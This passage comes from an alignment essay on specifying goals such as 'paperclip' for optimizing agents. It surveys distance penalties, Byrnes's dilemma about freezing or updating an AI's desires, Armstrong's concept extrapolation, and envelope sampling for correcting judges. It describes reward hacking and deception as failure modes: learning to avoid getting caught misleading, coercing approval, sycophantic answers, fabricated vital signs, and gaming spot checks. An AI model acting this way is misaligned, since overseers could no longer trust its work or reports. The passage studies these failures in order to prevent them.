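Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies take in the same state, while theirs compares how often the policies visit each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only slightly but eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range, which a penalty on states detects.

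They tested both changes in four simulated environments and on a language model. The table shows each method's median true reward (higher is better) at its best penalty strength.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
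| blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the language model, comparing actions and comparing states are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. This improvement is small, while the one for blood sugar is large. Selecting the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have, though the chi-squared penalty on states worked over a wider range of strengths. On the pandemic task, every penalty left most of the possible improvement unrealized because it kept the policy close to a mediocre base policy.

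### Byrnes's dilemma

Quantilizers and distance penalties restrict an agent's actions rather than its desires. To illustrate the difference, Steven Byrnes notes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that he has long wanted to visit Paris but has never gone. He also expects that advanced AIs will have to carry out unfamiliar plans to compete with uncontrolled AIs that do so. If he is right, designers cannot rely on keeping behaviour close to a base distribution, so the agent's desires themselves have to be sound.

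Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns somewhat as he thinks the brain does. One learning process improves its model of the world, and another adjusts its desires to fit a fixed reward function. A person who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only their world model, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it acquires a desire. The AI must keep improving its world model to be useful, but designers could stop the updates to its desires.

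If the updates continue, the desires come to fit the reward function ever more closely, including its errors. An AI that is rewarded for human approval may learn to force people to approve. If the updates stop, the AI keeps a desire for something like "human flourishing", as it understood the concept at the time. As it learns more, the associations that make up the concept change, and nothing corrects how it applies the concept to new cases. With paperclips, an agent whose reward comes from a camera would eventually want whatever triggers the camera, while one whose desires stopped changing early would have to decide about B on its own.

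Byrnes doubts that stopping training early would give an AI the intended desires. Statisticians often stop early because a model learns the simple, genuine pattern before random details, but the intended goal may not be the simpler one. For example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require an AI to model what other people believe. Getting caught has a more immediate effect, because it annoys people, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn the second goal first, which would leave no good moment to stop. One reader of the essay added that the two problems can occur together, so even a well-chosen compromise between them would not be enough.

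A more promising approach is to allow updates only in certain situations. Byrnes suggests that human compassion works this way. People learn to recognize others' feelings in their presence, and what they have learned still affects them when they are alone, but it isn't updated then. This may be why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even if they would get away with it. A comparable rule for a paperclip agent would be to revise the concept only when someone tries a clip on paper, not when the only evidence comes from a camera. The comparison is not Byrnes's, and it assumes that the agent can't stage the trial.

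Byrnes is unsure what an agent would do when a frozen concept gives conflicting answers. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the confused concept with new ones that it has no feelings about. He thinks people underestimate this danger because "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When they ask themselves whether some strange future is an example of it, they use all of their moral judgment, which makes the concept seem easy to extend. An AI without human instincts would have only the concept to guide it.

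The illusion should be weaker for paperclips, since "paperclip" isn't a term of praise. But a person who wonders whether an odd object counts as a paperclip may still ask whether it would hold papers together, which again draws on something besides the concept.

One reader who pointed to the moral reasoning of current language models also argued that much of morality comes from culture and explicit argument rather than instinct, and that human instincts have a poor record, since almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history. The reader concluded that a model that has absorbed the culture might extend moral concepts better than a randomly chosen person. Another who pointed to the models' moral reasoning guessed that Byrnes's own moral judgments, after a day's reflection, would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's.

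Byrnes conceded in reply that he may have been thinking about the illusion wrongly, and that language models as people use them today are "basically fine", mainly because they learn by imitating human writing. But he expects later systems to depend more on reinforcement learning, or to drop imitation altogether, and expects competition to favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules.

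The readers' evidence counts against the claim that only a being with human instincts can extend human concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts would survive optimization. When someone describes a strange scenario and asks a model about it, the model isn't searching for scenarios it would misjudge. Robometer, too, distinguished most successes from failures before a policy started to train against it.

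### Revising the concept without new rewards

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, avoids one side of Byrnes's dilemma because the agent revises its concept without receiving further rewards that could mislead it. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes "model splintering", which happens when the features on which someone built a goal no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation then extends the concept to the new situation. Sometimes there is one obvious way to do this, as with a car in a new colour, and sometimes there are several. The old concept of temperature, for example, was extended in two ways, one in physics and the other in the study of how warm things feel.

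In one test case, an AI gets rewards for pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and none for pictures of unsmiling people labelled "sad". As long as face and text agree, the AI doesn't need to distinguish them. Once it can change the text, it can produce unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the two features no longer go together and to generate several hypotheses about what earned the reward.

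This is difficult because almost any picture has far more than two features. Armstrong describes images in which a handwritten 0 stands above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the upper and the lower digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to sort the images. Unlabelled images can show which features matter. If many of them have a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between upper and lower digits, but if they instead mix the left and right halves of digits, a different distinction is useful.

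In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this method to the video game in which agents learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their algorithm, ACE, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards, and produced two candidate goals: reaching the end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the correct goal, which takes one bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

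| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| random movement to the right | 55.5% |
| standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The standard agent hardly did better than random movement, since it got the coin only when the coin happened to be on its way. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. This is good evidence that ACE changed the goal, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that goal misgeneralization is solved. The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, and without a comparison agent trained on the true reward in such levels, it is hard to tell whether these failures came from the goal or from a lack of skill. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived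 at exactly the two goals that people had in mind.

A single bit was enough because only two candidates remained. In the earlier calculation, 64 rules fitted the labelled clips and pencils, and choosing among them would take at least six yes-or-no answers, or 14 with the extra feature of being on a desk, which still isn't many. The more serious problem is that the unlabelled data must include objects that have one feature without another. If a factory has never made a clip-shaped wire too small to grip, its data give the agent no reason to distinguish shape from grip. By the time a search has produced such wires in bulk, the agent may already have settled on shape.

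Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong saw good progress with only half of the 50 examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none. On the podcast, he said that no theory guarantees that concept extrapolation will succeed or shows that it must fail. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a later method, which looks for training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. The intended and learned goals tend to require different actions in these levels, and nobody has to identify the levels beforehand. But the method assumes that such levels are available in training and that the reward in them is reliable. Its developers acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the goal there as uncertain. The prudent version of ACE already does something similar.

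### Testing products in use

The theories of artifacts suggest further ways to hold the boundary of "paperclip". They weren't designed as safeguards for AI, so the following proposals are inferences. Under the functional theories, paperclips are for holding paper, so the obvious safeguard is to try them on paper. A person or machine takes clips at random, uses them, and rewards the agent only if they work. This is the kind of test that Christiano wanted, and it ensures that designs continue to be copied partly because they hold paper. As in the repair to Robometer's pictures, the missing distinction comes from outside the scorer.

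If 1 per cent of a batch is defective, a random sample of 299 clips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one defective clip. Reviewing them at 30 seconds per clip takes only about two and a half hours, however large the batch is. A standard that allowed only one defect in a million would require about three million trials.

The trial is also a new proxy. If it lasts 30 seconds, the cheapest clip that passes may lose its grip after a minute. If the tester measures only grip, the agent may use a coating that stains the paper or poisons the user, as in the burrito problem. Longer and more varied trials help, but they cost more and still cover only what somebody thought to test. An agent that can tell which clips will be tested can make those properly and skimp on the rest. Testing would also reject some things that people call paperclips, such as giant ones for display, and it wouldn't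 work for neckties, which don't do anything that a tester could measure.

### Tying membership to the original makers

The earlier repairs to Thomasson's condition suggest defining a paperclip by the concept held by human makers up to some date. This stops gradual drift, and the agent can't change what past makers had in mind. It can destroy or falsify the records, but if its goal concerns the makers' concept itself, this would bring it no closer to that goal, just as a picture of a strawberry doesn't help an agent that wants a real one.

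As with any fixed concept, the agent would reject genuine innovations. Exceptions for new human designs would reduce this problem, but would give the agent a reason to influence human designers.

The proposal freezes the concept, so it leads to the problem Byrnes described. Past makers had no view about most objects an optimizer could produce, so the agent would have to work out what they would have thought. It would also have to identify the makers and their concept again whenever its world model changed. If it got either wrong, its goal would be stable but mistaken.

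### Asking users about new cases

The agent could ask people instead of guessing. Juvshik's view that a group can sometimes overrule a maker gives this some support, since users would then help determine what counts as a paperclip. But it is hard to know what to ask about. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) shows that labels on typical outputs may hardly help. It proposes envelope sampling, which involves working out what a model would produce if it were already optimized against the current judge, giving extra weight to the less likely of those outputs, and asking people about a sample.

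In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions from users who believed a wrong answer, and an automated judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing the model against the judge raised its error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33 per cent, because nearly all of those answers were right and the labels added no new information. Using 256 labels from envelope sampling instead reduced the error rate to 2.1 per cent.

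In a more realistic experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write medical notes. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. With eight typical notes, the share of generated notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent during training. With eight envelope notes, it fell to 1.0 per cent. A language model assessed the notes in place of doctors, so the experiment shows that the judge moved closer to that model's standard, but not necessarily to a doctor's.

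The clip factory shows why so few labels can be enough. A sample of eight objects from the base distribution has less than an 8 per cent chance of including a look-alike. Under strong optimization (β = 0.01), look-alikes make up 88 per cent of the output, so a sample of eight is almost certain to include one. The repair for retrained scorers used stored failures from earlier policies, and this method adds failures that a later policy would produce. But it requires an optimized policy, or a good simulation of one, before anyone has corrected the judge. This is safe for trivia and paperclips, but would be unsafe for an agent whose first optimized plan could do lasting damage.

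Users also have to be able to answer, and Malt and Johnson's ratings suggest that people often can't decide about borderline objects. The agent would need a rule for these cases. It could treat doubt as a refusal, which would bring back the narrow concept and its drawbacks, or follow the majority, which would hide the disagreement. Answers may also depend on how the agent describes the object. Someone who sees an enlarged photograph of B may call it a paperclip, then change their mind on learning that B is too small to see.

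As with van Inwagen's definition, the agent might also find it easier to change people's minds than to bend wire. Designers could tell the agent to use the answers people would have given before it spoke to them. That would remove the incentive to persuade, but the agent would again have to guess what people would have said about objects they had never considered.
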